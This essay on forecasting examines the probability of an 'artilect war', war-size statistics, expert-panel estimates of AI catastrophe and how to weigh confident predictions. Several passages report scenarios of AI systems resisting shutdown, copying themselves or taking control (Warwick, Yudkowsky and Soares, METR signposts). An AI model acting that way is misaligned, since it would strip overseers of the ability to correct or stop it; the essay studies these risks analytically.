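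Unlike a rain forecast, a forecast about people can affect what it predicts. The sociologist Robert Merton named the self-fulfilling prophecy in 1948, using the example of a sound bank that fails because people believe it is about to fail and withdraw their money. A forecast can also defeat itself, as when a warning about traffic persuades drivers to take another road.

Predictions like Hinton's had some self-defeating effect. In a 2019 survey of 322 Canadian medical students, Bo Gong and colleagues found that, of those who would otherwise have made radiology their first choice, about one in six wouldn't consider it because they were anxious about AI. If enough students do this, a forecast of too many radiologists helps cause a shortage. But the survey recorded only what students intended, and American training programs kept growing, so the effect on the number of radiologists was probably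 small.

A false rumor of success prompted OpenAI to attempt its Navier–Stokes proof. Similarly, if employers stop hiring graduates because they expect AI to do the work soon, entry-level jobs could disappear before AI can do them.

A forecaster can sometimes allow for how people will react to a forecast. Suppose there is a 60% chance of a surplus of radiologists if nobody predicts one, and every 10 percentage points in a published forecast lower the real chance by 4 points, because some students choose other fields. Publishing a forecast of 60% would reduce the real chance to 36%. A published forecast of about 43% would be accurate, because 60 − 0.4 × 43 is roughly 43. Economists proved in the 1950s that a forecast that stays accurate after publication exists under fairly general conditions. To find it, the forecaster has to know how people will respond, and for a new technology that is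 usually a guess.

This makes forecasts harder to score, because a warning that people act on can prevent what it predicted and so look wrong. It also gives forecasters who were wrong an easy excuse. The best protection is for forecasters to say in advance what they expect if people ignore the warning and if people act on it. Hinton could also have predicted how many radiologists hospitals would want to hire in 2026, which depends much less on how many students took his advice.

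## Estimating the chance of a war over machines or against them

De Garis once called the artilect war "almost certain", but he never showed how he got from his story to a probability. Others can make a rough estimate from the history of war, the steps his scenario requires and the forecasts of expert panels. They first have to decide which war they mean, because people use "AI war" for several events with very different probabilities.

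### Four kinds of conflict

De Garis's war is between people. They fight over whether anyone should build artilects, and they start before artilects exist.

Kevin Warwick's *March of the Machines* is about conflict between machines and people. Warwick argued that arms races would push armies to give robots more independence, and that machines able to modify themselves might come to resist being switched off. He thought a takeover was almost inevitable once machines were more intelligent than people. Two reviewers in the journal *Human Physiology* replied that people could use other machines against the ones that rebelled, which is a fair point unless all the machines rebel together.

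Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute expect machines to take control without much of a war. They argue in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, that superhuman AI made with anything like current methods would pursue goals that nobody chose. Soares said in a 2025 Clearer Thinking podcast interview, *Will AI superintelligence kill us all?*, that such systems would rearrange the world for their own purposes and "we die as a side effect".

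Only one of the four, armies using AI in ordinary wars, has already happened. Vision of Humanity's *How AI is transforming conflict and peace* describes Ukraine, Gaza and the 2026 Iran war as testing grounds for military AI. More such wars are likely. In late 2025 the Atlantic Council, a think tank, asked nearly 450 strategists and foresight specialists about the next ten years. The futures they described in *Welcome to 2036* include a conflict over Taiwan that threatens to become a world war. Both sides would certainly use AI, but they would be fighting over Taiwan.

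Some cases would be hard to classify. Yudkowsky wrote in *Time* in 2023 that governments should be willing to destroy a rogue data center by airstrike. If one country bombed another's data centers to stop it from building superhuman AI, and a war followed, the two states would be using AI to fight over whether to build more of it. It seems fair to count this as an artilect war, although de Garis imagined camps that cut across countries. As of 2026, this is probably the most plausible way for such a war to start.

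### How often very large wars happen

Lewis Fry Richardson, a British pioneer of weather forecasting, thought that wars between states break out at random, at a steady average rate, and that their sizes follow a power law. Under a power law, huge wars are rare, but much more common than most people would guess from ordinary wars.

In *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars*, Clauset (2019) tested both claims on 95 wars from 1823 to 2003 and found that the record fits them well. To show how strange power laws are, he imagines that Americans' heights followed one, with the same average as now. About 180 million people would be 17 centimeters tall, and one would be as tall as the Empire State Building. Someone could measure people in random order for a very long time before meeting anyone who changed their idea of how tall people can be.

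For wars with at least 7,061 battle deaths, Clauset's fitted curve gives roughly:

Chance that a new war has at least x battle deaths = 0.54 × (x / 7,061)^−0.53

The 0.54 is the share of the 95 wars that reached 7,061 deaths. Because the exponent is small, a war ten times as deadly is only about 3.4 times as rare. The Second World War had 16.6 million battle deaths in these data, and a new war has about a 0.9% chance of being that large. Wars have started every 1.91 years on average, or about 52 per century. The chance that at least one of those 52 is that large is about 37%. Clauset's figure is 43% because he averages over many curves that fit the data instead of using the single best one.

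The same formula can give a first estimate of the chance of de Garis's artilect war, if we assume such a war kills at least two billion people. That total includes civilians, while Clauset counts only battle deaths. Cirillo and Taleb (2015), in *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts*, put total deaths in the Second World War at about 73 million, or 4.4 for every battle death. At that ratio, a war that kills two billion people has about 455 million battle deaths. The formula gives each new war a 0.15% chance of getting that large. With about 39 new wars between 2027 and 2100, the chance that at least one does is roughly 6%. If the exponent is off by one standard error, the chance could be as low as 3% or as high as 12%.

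This 6% covers wars of every cause, and hardly any of the 95 wars were about whether to build a technology. The nearest case may be the 2003 invasion of Iraq, which the American government justified mainly as a way to stop weapons programs. If one in ten of this century's largest wars is about building AI, a far higher share than past wars over building any technology, the chance of such a war is about 0.6%.

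Clauset would object to this use of his curve, for a war 27 times as large as any in the data. He did a similar calculation for a war with a billion battle deaths and got a median wait of 1,339 years. But he told Brian Gallagher, in Nautilus' *Why Our Postwar Long Peace Is Fragile*, that nobody should treat such numbers as predictions. He uses them to test whether the process that produces wars could always have been the same. He thinks it probably couldn't, because human history is long enough that a war of that size should have happened already.

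The formula also doesn't account for the size of the world's population. According to Cirillo and Taleb, no conflict has killed a larger share of humanity than China's Three Kingdoms period in the third century, which killed 19%. Two billion deaths would be about a quarter of the people alive today. In his section of *Forecasting* (2020), a survey of forecasting methods, Cirillo recommends statistical tools for extreme events, which can include the limit that a war can't kill more people than exist.

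### Whether war is declining

No war since 1945 has come close to the Second World War, and some scholars think the world has become permanently more peaceful. If they are right, 6% is too high, but it is hard to tell from the numbers whether they are. Clauset defines a large war as one with at least 26,625 battle deaths. There were ten between 1914 and 1939 and only five between 1940 and 2003. He simulated histories in which the risk never changes and found a 62% chance of a stretch at least that peaceful. The calm would have to last about 100 more years to be good statistical evidence of a change.

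Cirillo and Taleb reach a similar conclusion from 565 conflicts over 2,000 years. Wars with at least five million deaths have come 93 years apart on average, but the gaps are so irregular that 60 years without one is very little evidence that such wars have become rarer. A blog post from the University of Oslo analyzes the same data on battle deaths as Clauset and reaches partly different conclusions, so the dispute isn't over. Even the psychologist Steven Pinker, who made the best-known case that violence has declined, calls a war with a billion deaths extremely unlikely but "not astronomically unlikely" in a passage that *Hemoclysm Working Paper* quotes.

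It also matters whether an artilect war would be more like a war between states or a civil war. Since 1946 there have been about five times as many civil wars as wars between states, but civil wars have averaged about 21,000 battle deaths, compared with 93,000 for wars between states. *Escalation dynamics and the severity of wars* (Clauset, Walter and colleagues, 2025) finds that large wars mostly start small and escalate. In any further year of a war, there is about a 10% chance that the yearly death toll at least doubles and a 1% chance that it rises at least tenfold. Civil wars tend to de-escalate once they become very deadly, but wars between states do not.

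De Garis's Terrans and Cosmists live in the same countries, so a war between them would be a worldwide civil war. On this evidence, it would be more likely to start than a war between states, but much less likely to kill billions. A war that began with an attack on a foreign data center would be more likely to escalate without limit. Nobody could predict the size of the civil war with much precision. When Clauset and colleagues simulated future civil wars in the United States, China, India and Nigeria, most results ranged from 1,000 to a million deaths.

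### De Garis's line through three wars

De Garis gets his figure of billions of deaths from a graph. He puts the Napoleonic Wars at 1 million, the First World War at 20 million and the Second at 50–100 million, then continues the curve to the late 21st century.

The projected death toll depends almost entirely on which curve is used. If the Second World War killed 75 million people and the artilect war happens around 2080, a straight line from the Napoleonic Wars through the Second World War reaches about 150 million deaths. Extending the annual percentage growth between those two wars gives 6.6 billion. Extending the growth rate between the two world wars gives more than 80 billion, about ten times the number of people alive. Three data points are too few to show which curve is right, or whether war deaths follow a curve at all.

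De Garis also chose wars that set records for deaths over his period, so the death tolls he used could only rise. Cirillo and Taleb's list includes the An Lushan rebellion in eighth-century China, with about 13 million deaths, and they put the First World War at about 15 million. A graph of just those two wars would be almost flat for more than 1,100 years. The Chinese figure could be ten times too high, because it comes partly from tax records and the rebellion may have reduced the number of tax collectors as well as taxpayers. Even so, a method isn't a good basis for a forecast if its results depend so much on which war is chosen first.

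The existence of nuclear weapons is a much better argument that a war could kill billions. Cirillo and Taleb, who see no trend in the history of war, still think that people now have the means to kill everyone. This makes de Garis's death toll possible, but it is not evidence that a war will start. Neither is his graph, which is only about how deadly a war would be if it happened.

### Multiplying the steps

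Another way to estimate the chance is to break de Garis's story into steps. His war requires at least six. Artilects have to become possible this century, but slowly enough for people to organize. Whether to build them has to become the main political divide, the camps have to arm, one of them has to try to win by force, and the other has to be able to fight back. Finally, the war has to kill at least two billion people.

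The chance of the whole story is the chance of the first step, times the chance of the second if the first has happened, and so on. It falls quickly even when every step is likely:

| Chance of each step | Chance of all six |
|---|---|
| 98.3% | 90% |
| 90% | 53% |
| 80% | 26% |
| 50% | 1.6% |

To be 90% sure of the war, de Garis would need to be more than 98% sure of every step. Few people are that sure of anything about the politics of the 2070s. Suppose the six steps have chances of 80%, 40%, 30%, 30%, 50% and 20%. The result is 0.3%, about half of the estimate from war statistics. Both numbers depend on guesses, so their closeness is weak evidence that either is right.

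The first good objection to this method is that the steps are connected. Suppose there is an even chance that the public becomes very frightened of AI, and that each step has a 95% chance if it does and a 65% chance if it doesn't. Each step then has an 80% chance on average, and multiplying six of those gives 26%. But the right answer is the average of 0.95⁶ and 0.65⁶, which is 41%. Multiplying is correct only if the forecaster estimates the chance of each step assuming that all the earlier ones have happened. For example, an attack is much more likely in a world where armed Terrans and Cosmists already exist than it seems today.

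There may also be several routes to war. Three independent routes with a 26% chance each give a 60% chance that at least one leads to war. De Garis has described two, a Terran coup on Earth and a secret Cosmist project in the asteroid belt, and an airstrike on a data center would be a third. But additional routes strengthen his case only if they are reasonably likely. Ten routes with a 0.3% chance each give only a 3% chance of war.

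The most practical objection is that people who split a claim into steps tend to give each step a moderate probability, which makes almost any long story look very unlikely. In August 2015 Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump had to survive to win the Republican nomination. He assumed a 50% chance of surviving each stage and got about a 2% chance of winning, but Trump won the nomination. A candidate who survives the first few stages has usually shown strengths that make the later ones easier, and some of the stages may not have been real obstacles.

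Tetlock's experts made the opposite mistake when they assigned probabilities to detailed scenarios for the breakup of Canada, and the total came to far more than 100%. People overestimate the chance of a detailed story when they picture it as a whole and underestimate it when they multiply cautious guesses about its parts. It makes sense to estimate the chance both ways and to be suspicious if the answers are far apart.

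In *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, Bates multiplied the chances of each step toward a catastrophe from out-of-control AGI and got a best estimate of about 1.6%, but he argues that an average is misleading when the steps are very uncertain. If there are six steps, and the true chance of each is equally likely to be 10% or 90%, the average chance of the whole chain is 1.6%. But the typical case, with three likely steps and three unlikely ones, has a chance of only 0.07%, because a few very dangerous cases pull the average up. Bates concludes that we probably live in a world where the risk is low. A forecaster who has to give one number should still give the average, because nobody knows which case is the real one.

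### What expert panels expect

Between May 19 and June 10, 2026, LEAP asked its members about AI disasters. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives the results. The worst event LEAP asked about was an AI-caused catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years. The table shows the median expert's forecasts.

| AI progress up to 2030 | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
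|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

Panelists on both sides of the debate thought faster progress raises the risk because governments and society have less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether smaller disasters would frighten governments into acting before a larger one killed a tenth of humanity.

The panel thought smaller disasters were likely. The median expert gave a 62% chance that by 2050 AI will cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage. The median superforecaster said 70% and the median member of the public 35%. Forecasters most often expected such an event to come from errors in critical infrastructure or from cyberattacks, with military systems next. An AI error that crashed one passenger plane could meet this threshold, which is far below the scale of a war, so the 62% is not an estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe.

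The XPT's participants had given their estimates four years earlier. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, the median expert put the chance of human extinction by 2100, from any cause, at 6%, and the median superforecaster at 1%. For a catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of humanity, the figures were 20% and 9%. The two groups disagreed most about AI and least about nuclear war. For extinction caused by AI, the median was 3% among AI experts and 0.38% among superforecasters.

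None of these numbers is the probability of an artilect war. LEAP asked about catastrophes that AI causes directly, but in de Garis's story people kill each other before the dangerous machines exist. Estimates of extinction don't measure the chance of his war either, because he expects billions of deaths but not necessarily everyone's. Other events, such as machines taking control or terrorists using AI to make a biological weapon, probably account for most of the risk in these forecasts.

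The panel's forecasts do set an upper limit on the chance of an artilect war, though. The median LEAP expert gave a 15% chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2100 if AI progress is rapid. A war that killed two billion people within five years would be one such catastrophe, so anyone who accepts the 15% has to give the artilect war a lower chance than that. De Garis's "almost certain" is at least six times that limit.

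### When the end is easier to predict than the route

Yudkowsky and Soares are about as confident as de Garis, and they have a serious argument that such confidence can be reasonable. Quirk's *Is It Cringe To Believe AI Will Kill Us All?* quotes the passage from their book that explains it. It's easy to predict that a lottery player will lose, even though nobody can predict which numbers the player will pick or which will come up. Likewise, an ice cube in hot water will melt, though nobody can calculate where each molecule will go. A forecaster can be sure of an outcome without knowing how it will come about if nearly every possible course of events leads to it.

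Yudkowsky and Soares give a good argument against always estimating the chance of an outcome by multiplying the probabilities of the steps leading to it. Their book includes a detailed story of how AI kills everyone, but they say in their online supplement, *Resources for Part II*, that the story isn't a prediction. They agree that any one path becomes very unlikely after a few choices, but they forecast that other paths would end just as badly.

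Their argument depends on how they know where the paths lead. People know that ice melts because they have a well-tested theory of heat and have watched it happen countless times, and they can work out lottery odds by counting tickets. There are no past cases of superhuman AI. Soares relies on an analogy with evolution, which shaped people to reproduce but produced people who invented birth control, and on current AI systems that behave in ways their makers tried to prevent. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, object that a book with such a title should be full of evidence that everyone will die, and that it isn't. The evolution argument gives a reason to worry that training can produce unwanted goals, but much less reason to be nearly certain that those goals would kill everyone.

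The argument helps de Garis even less, because an artilect war is more like a sequence of events than an outcome. It requires particular sides to fight in a particular order before the machines take over. The war might never happen if governments agreed on a ban, machines improved too quickly for anyone to organize, or people got used to them. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right about how AI would kill everyone, that could happen before de Garis's camps formed.

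De Garis's favorite precedent doesn't support one reply he could make, that someone will fight whatever happens when the survival of the species is at stake. He compares the artilect question to the question of who should own capital, which divided the world between capitalists and communists. That dispute led to many deadly wars, including a Chinese civil war with more than a million battle deaths after 1946. But it ended without the war people feared most, even though both sides had nuclear weapons and thought their way of life was at stake.

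### Are the probabilities worth anything?

Narayanan and Kapoor think governments should ignore numbers like these. In AI as Normal Technology's *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, they argue that a forecaster can justify a probability to a skeptic in only a few ways. One is to count similar past events, as car insurers do. Another is to use a reliable theory. Scientists can estimate the risk from giant asteroids because they have seen thousands of small impacts and understand the physics. Narayanan and Kapoor call estimates of human extinction caused by AI "feelings dressed up as numbers" because forecasters have no similar events or theory to use and must rely on personal judgment.

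The XPT's participants disagreed widely, even after spending months on the questions and reading each other's arguments. A quarter of the AI experts put the chance of extinction from AI at 12% or more, and another quarter put it at 0.25% or less. The wording of a question can change estimates even more. When the Forecasting Research Institute asked members of the public about the chance of extinction, their estimates were about a million times lower if they were asked for odds, such as "1 in 1,000", instead of percentages. Experts are probably less easily swayed by wording, but nobody had tested that when the results came out.

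The choice of experts also affects the estimates. About 42% of the XPT's experts said they had been to an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Many people in that movement worry about extinction.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a good record on other questions doesn't solve the problem. They imagine one forecaster who always knows the true probability of an event and another who is just as good but never gives a probability below 1%. If the true probabilities were spread evenly from 0 to 100%, telling the two apart would take about a hundred million forecasts with the logarithmic score and about a trillion with the Brier score.

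Those numbers are so large partly because only 1% of the events in the example are rare enough to matter. A test that used only rare events would be far quicker. If a forecaster gives a 1% chance to each of 300 independent disasters and none of them happens, those estimates are probably too high, because a correct 1% estimate would produce that result only 5% of the time. But it's hard to find 300 independent disasters that have much in common with an artilect war, and it would take far more disasters to tell a chance of 1 in 10,000 from 1 in a million. So Narayanan and Kapoor are right in practice, although their example overstates the difficulty.

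According to the Forecasting Research Institute, XPT participants' accuracy on the questions that had resolved by 2025 was almost unrelated to how worried they were about disasters by 2100, so we can't use their records to judge whether 3% or 0.38% is the better estimate. Narayanan and Kapoor had suggested that anyone who uses these forecasts should prefer the superforecasters'. The later results weaken that advice, because the two groups were about equally accurate on the short-term questions.

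More evidence may not settle the matter soon, either. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, two groups, one worried about AI and one not, looked for near-term events that would change their minds. The groups were about 20 percentage points apart on the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100. The answer to one of the best questions they found would be expected to narrow that gap by only about one point.

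There are reasonable replies to Narayanan and Kapoor. They write that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk of extinction, and Aryeh Englander, in a comment at AI Snake Oil, asked how they could know that if nobody can estimate the risk. A Metaculus product manager argues in *A case for nuanced risk assessment* that stating probabilities makes forecasters accountable, because others can track who turns out to be right. This works well for forecasts of AI progress but not for forecasts of extinction, since nobody would be left to check. Governments also can't avoid the question by refusing to use numbers, because a government that does nothing about a risk is treating it as small.

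Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that would do some good whether the risk is high or negligible. That seems sensible when estimates differ by a factor of 100, but some policies, such as halting the largest training runs, look good only if the risk is fairly high. A government needs at least a rough estimate of the risk to decide on those.

### An event with no precedent

The fact that nobody has ever fought an artilect war is very weak evidence that nobody will, because until recently nobody was close to building machines more intelligent than people. History up to now would contain no artilect wars whether such machines had a 90% chance of leading to war or a 0.1% chance. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, titotal makes a similar point about deaths caused by AI. So few have happened that a trend based on them would probably give a tiny risk of extinction,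 but that trend would describe today's systems, and people are worried about future ones.

For the same reason, the lack of precedent can't justify certainty. To be nearly sure of a war, de Garis would have to rule out everything else people might do, but he has no past cases of people facing this choice. The best anyone can do is to start from partly similar events, such as very large wars and bitter ideological disputes, and keep the estimate well away from both 0% and 100%.

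On the evidence here, a reasonable estimate is about a 0.5% chance that a war mainly over whether to build very intelligent machines will kill two billion people by 2100. This estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction. Violence on a smaller scale is much more likely. Even 0.5% is a lot for an event this bad, since it amounts to 10 million expected deaths.

The estimate should rise if, for example, a government attacks another country's data centers or an armed movement forms against AI companies. Ordinary regulation could raise or lower it. The median expert and the median superforecaster on the LEAP panel both gave a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union will restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. If voters can slow AI down through their governments, Terrans have less reason to plan a coup. But a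 strict ban would need enforcement, and a country that refused to obey it might give the others a reason to go to war.

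## Deciding how much weight a confident forecast deserves

When a researcher says that something will happen, the statement is evidence, and Bayes' rule shows how far it should move a reader. The reader needs an estimate from before they heard the statement. They also need a ratio: how likely the researcher would be to say this if it were true, divided by how likely they would be to say it if it were false. Then:

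New odds = old odds × ratio

A starting estimate of 5% is the same as odds of 1 to 19. If the researcher is twice as likely to make the claim when it is true as when it is false, the odds become 2 to 19, or 9.5%. If the researcher is five times as likely, the odds become 5 to 19, or 21%. The table shows the results for other starting estimates.

| Ratio | Starting from 0.5% | Starting from 5% | Starting from 30% |
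|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5% | 5% | 30% |
| 2 | 1.0% | 9.5% | 46% |
| 5 | 2.5% | 21% | 68% |
| 10 | 4.8% | 34% | 81% |

A researcher's confidence should change a reader's estimate only to the extent that the researcher is more likely to express it if the forecast is true than if it is false. To raise the estimate from 5% to 90%, the researcher would have to be 171 times as likely to express that confidence if the forecast were true, and hardly anyone is that reliable about the distant future.

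### What sets the ratio

The likelihood ratio is 1 if the researcher would have made the prediction either way. Most of de Garis's evidence would look the same whether or not a war breaks out in 2080, so his conviction has little connection to the outcome. He has repeated the warning for more than 25 years, so hearing it again in 2026 adds almost no new evidence. A generous ratio of 1.2 would raise an estimate from 0.5% to 0.6%.

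A confident forecast deserves more weight when the researcher has seen something other people haven't. A lab director who predicts that AI will pass a test by spring may have watched a model nearly pass it last week, and would probably have kept quiet if the model had done badly. A forecast also deserves more weight when it goes against the forecaster's interests, as when a founder tells investors that the product will be two years late. This is good evidence that the founder believes the forecast, though people are often wrong about what they sincerely believe.

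If the researcher gives reasons for a forecast, readers should judge those reasons first. They should then give the forecast itself extra weight only for whatever they couldn't check themselves, because otherwise they count the same evidence twice.

Published numbers help show what a researcher believes. Many readers of Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues' *AI 2027* (2025) thought the forecasters expected AGI in 2027. In November 2025 the forecasters added a note explaining that 2027 had been their most likely year for AGI, and that their medians were somewhat later. The most likely year can still be unlikely, since a forecaster might give 2027 a 15% chance and every other year less.

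A forecaster's record on similar questions matters most, but it is easy to treat questions as more similar than they are. In *Forecasting alpha is running out*, Nardo (2026) reviewed *What 2026 Looks Like*, a forecast that Kokotajlo wrote in 2021. Its technical claims mostly held up. Kokotajlo expected chatbots that write notes to themselves while reasoning, followed by agents, and he was about right on the size of the largest training run in 2024. He was mostly wrong about politics and culture, where he expected a big surge in AI propaganda and an internet split into ideological camps, each with its own software.

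Nardo, who shares much of Kokotajlo's outlook, concludes that forecasters like him did well by taking trends on a graph seriously, but that no such graph exists for how voters will react to job losses. A reader might reasonably give Kokotajlo a likelihood ratio of 5 for a claim about what AI will be able to do and 1.5 for a claim about what governments will do. A starting estimate of 5% would then rise to 21% for the first claim and only 7% for the second.

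### Confidence and attention

Readers don't hear from a random sample of forecasters. If newspapers look for the most alarming prediction among a thousand researchers, they will find one who predicts disaster whether or not disaster is coming. The likelihood ratio for "a researcher predicts disaster" is then close to 1, so the report is little evidence either way.

There is some evidence that confidence attracts more attention than accuracy. Tetlock found that his most prominent experts tended to be less accurate than obscure ones. Harford (2026), in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, recalls that disagreements about fundamentals among highly respected analysts of the cold war prompted that research. The analysts couldn't all have been right, so people must have been respecting them for something besides accuracy.

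Price and Stone (2004), in *Intuitive Evaluation of Likelihood Judgment Producers*, showed people forecasts from two imaginary financial advisers, one of whom gave more extreme probabilities than the results justified. Participants tended to prefer the overconfident adviser and to think that adviser knew more. In *Pundits* (2013), Smith and Wooten studied sports predictions on Twitter and estimated that sounding confident won a pundit more followers than being right.

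But people trust a confident person less once they see that the confidence was misplaced. In *Calibration Trumps Confidence as a Basis for Witness Credibility* (Tenney, MacCoun and colleagues, 2007), people judged witnesses in a mock trial. They found the confident witness more believable at first, but after learning that both witnesses had made a mistake, they trusted the one who had been unsure about that point. People can make this correction only after they see a mistake, and they won't see one in a forecast for the 2080s while its author is around to lose credibility. A forecaster who wants attention therefore risks much less by exaggerating a distant prediction than one about next year.

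### When to listen to a lone dissenter

Ignoring everyone who disagrees with the panel would be a mistake, because a whole group can make the same error, as most forecasters of AI's progress in mathematics did. One way to allow for this is to estimate the chance that the dissenter knows something the group doesn't. Suppose a panel gives an event a 2% chance and one researcher gives it 60%. If there is a 10% chance that the researcher is right about the odds and the panel is wrong, the combined estimate is 0.1 × 60% + 0.9 × 2%, or 7.8%, which is nearly four times the panel's figure but still far below the researcher's.

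The 10% should be higher if the dissenter can point to evidence the others haven't seen, or can explain their error in a way they would recognize. The explanation should be one that someone can check, such as "You are all averaging the old trend with the new one," rather than "You are all afraid to face the truth." The best sign is that the dissenter has already disagreed with the same group on shorter-term questions and been right. De Garis's claim is weak on all these grounds, because his arguments have been public for decades and he hasn't made a series of short-term forecasts to compare with anyone's.

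The economist Robert Aumann proved that perfectly rational people can't go on disagreeing if they start with the same beliefs and their current probabilities are common knowledge between them. But *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* notes that real people rarely start with the same beliefs, so a stubborn dissenter isn't necessarily irrational.

A commenter on a study by the Forecasting Research Institute argued well for siding with the group. Long, complicated arguments about the future are usually wrong, and if smart people with excellent forecasting records aren't persuaded by one, it probably isn't strong enough to be an exception. The commenter added that people who work on AI risk have more at stake, because if they are right, they are among the most important people in history. Siding with the group seems right as a default, but the case for it is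 weaker on AI progress, which people with excellent records have predicted badly.

### Signposts for a claim that comes due in 2100

Before 2100, readers can revise their estimate of how likely the artilect war is by choosing earlier events that would make it more or less likely and writing down beforehand how far each one would move the estimate. To be consistent, an estimate that would rise if an event happens must fall at least a little if it doesn't, so that the two possible results, weighted by their chances, average out to today's estimate.

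The table does this for three signposts, each starting from a 0.5% chance of war. The probabilities are rough guesses, which readers can replace with their own.

| Signpost | Deadline | Chance it happens | Chance of war if it does | Chance of war if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One government attacks another's data centers to slow its AI | 2030 | 5% | 2% | 0.42% |
| An openly Terran party wins seats in a national parliament | 2035 | 20% | 1% | 0.38% |
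| Opponents of smarter machines kill AI company chiefs in three separate attacks | 2050 | 5% | 3% | 0.37% |

These events are connected, so after one happens, the numbers in the other rows need updating. Setting fixed dates for revising the estimate, perhaps every second January, also helps. People who revisit a forecast only after dramatic news will keep raising it and never lower it after quiet years.

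McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Conditional Trees*, tested a more careful way of finding signposts. They asked 21 experts and three superforecasters which events would most change their estimates of the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100. Each event had to have at least a 10% chance of happening, either on its own or given the earlier events in its chain. The researchers turned the answers into 75 precise questions. Eight superforecasters then estimated how likely each event was and how much it would change their minds. A question scored well only if its event was likely enough and would change their minds enough, since a shocking event that almost certainly won't happen is a poor signpost.

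Among questions that resolve by 2030, the new ones were on average nine times as informative about extinction as the most popular AI questions on two forecasting sites. One of the best was whether by 2030 AI systems will have taken some basic power away from people on a large scale, for example by freezing the assets of at least 1% of a country's population for more than a year. It scored 3.55% of the maximum, which is the value of learning whether extinction will happen. Kurzweil's bet with Kapor about the Turing test scored 0.27%, so people can follow a famous milestone for years and learn very little about extinction.

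The exercise has limits. Eight people made quick guesses about very unlikely events, and the interviews and question-writing took a lot of work. Even the best question, about large-scale deaths caused by AI and a feeble response to them, scored only 6.3%.

Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, suggest measuring, in the meantime, how well forecasters predict one another's judgments. A forecaster who can't say what the other side would answer probably hasn't understood its case. But forecasters can predict one another's judgments very well and still be wrong about what will happen.

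### Getting opponents to work together

Another approach is adversarial collaboration, in which opponents agree in advance on what evidence would count and then look for it together. The Forecasting Research Institute ran one on AI risk in April and May 2023, with 11 people worried about an existential catastrophe and 11 skeptics, nine of them superforecasters. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on it, and the median worried participant spent 31.

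After eight weeks, the worried group's median had fallen from 25% to 20%, and the skeptics' had risen from 0.10% to 0.12%. Many participants said the arguments weren't what had changed their forecasts. By Bayes' rule, a skeptic at 0.12% would need evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 200 to reach 20%. A worried expert's word, with a ratio of 5, would raise the skeptic's estimate only to 0.6%.

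Each side could summarize the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding wasn't the main cause of the gap. The two groups also agreed that AI would probably surpass people at nearly all economically useful thinking by 2100, with median probabilities of 88% and 90%. But they disagreed about when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future. The worried group's median date was 2045, and the skeptics' was 2450. The skeptics gave a 30% chance of a very bad outcome from AI within the next thousand years, and the worried group gave 40%.

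The skeptics weren't complacent about AI in general, but they started from the assumption that the world usually changes slowly, while the worried group started from what happened to other large animals when humans arrived. Both sides said they would change their minds somewhat if an organization such as METR found by 2030 that AI had developed abilities like copying itself and avoiding shutdown, or found that it hadn't.

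Adversarial collaborations in other fields have had more success, perhaps because the opponents could run an experiment. Isch, Tetlock and Clark (2025) surveyed and interviewed 29 scholars from 13 such projects for *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*. About a third said someone had changed their view, about a quarter said nobody had, and most of the others gave a more complicated answer. The projects rarely produced a clear winner. Everyone who replied had finished or nearly finished a project, so the survey provides little evidence about collaborations that collapsed.

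### AI forecasters as a second opinion

Until recently, getting a skilled forecaster to check a researcher's claim could take weeks and cost thousands of dollars. In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, the blogger Scott Alexander describes asking an AI forecaster whether Americans will catch half as many colds by 2040. It took five minutes and $8 to read over 200 sources and estimate the chance at 7%. A second system estimated 8.8%, and a human superforecaster 5–10%.

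By the summer of 2026, the best AI systems were about as good as the best people at short-range forecasting. Harford reports that on ForecastBench, a test run by the Forecasting Research Institute, the typical superforecaster scored 68.9, the best AI systems 68.8 and ordinary people 62.8. A perfect forecaster would score 100, and one who always said 50% would score 50. Even superforecasters are therefore a long way from perfect, with a result equivalent to a Brier score of about 0.097.

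AI systems improved quickly at forecasting. In *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Human Superforecasters*, Lu (2025) tested leading models on 464 questions and found them still significantly worse than superforecasters. In February 2026, the median superforecaster on the LEAP panel expected AI to beat the ForecastBench standard by 2028, and the median expert by 2030. By July, several systems were statistically level with superforecasters, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*.

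Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* gives reasons for doubt. Good Judgment sells forecasts by human superforecasters, so it has an interest in the answer, but its points are fair:

- The superforecasters answered their questions in 2024, and AI systems now answer different ones. A statistical adjustment for difficulty has to bridge the gap.
- Many of the questions are about things like weather and share prices, where AI can simply process more data.
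- Developers enter many systems, so one of them may eventually beat the standard by luck.

As Good Judgment also pointed out, superforecasters were far ahead of AI systems early in the year on questions from prediction markets, which need more judgment. By July, one AI system ranked slightly above them on those questions too.

The Metaculus contests avoid the first problem because people and AI systems forecast the same questions in the same period. In spring 2025, a team of professional forecasters beat a team of the best bots by 20 points per question, which means the professionals gave roughly 22% more probability to what happened. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that a year later the lead was 0.26 points, a difference of about 0.3% that could easily be chance. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot. The choice of bots also matters, since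 a team of all 274 did far worse than a team of the top ten.

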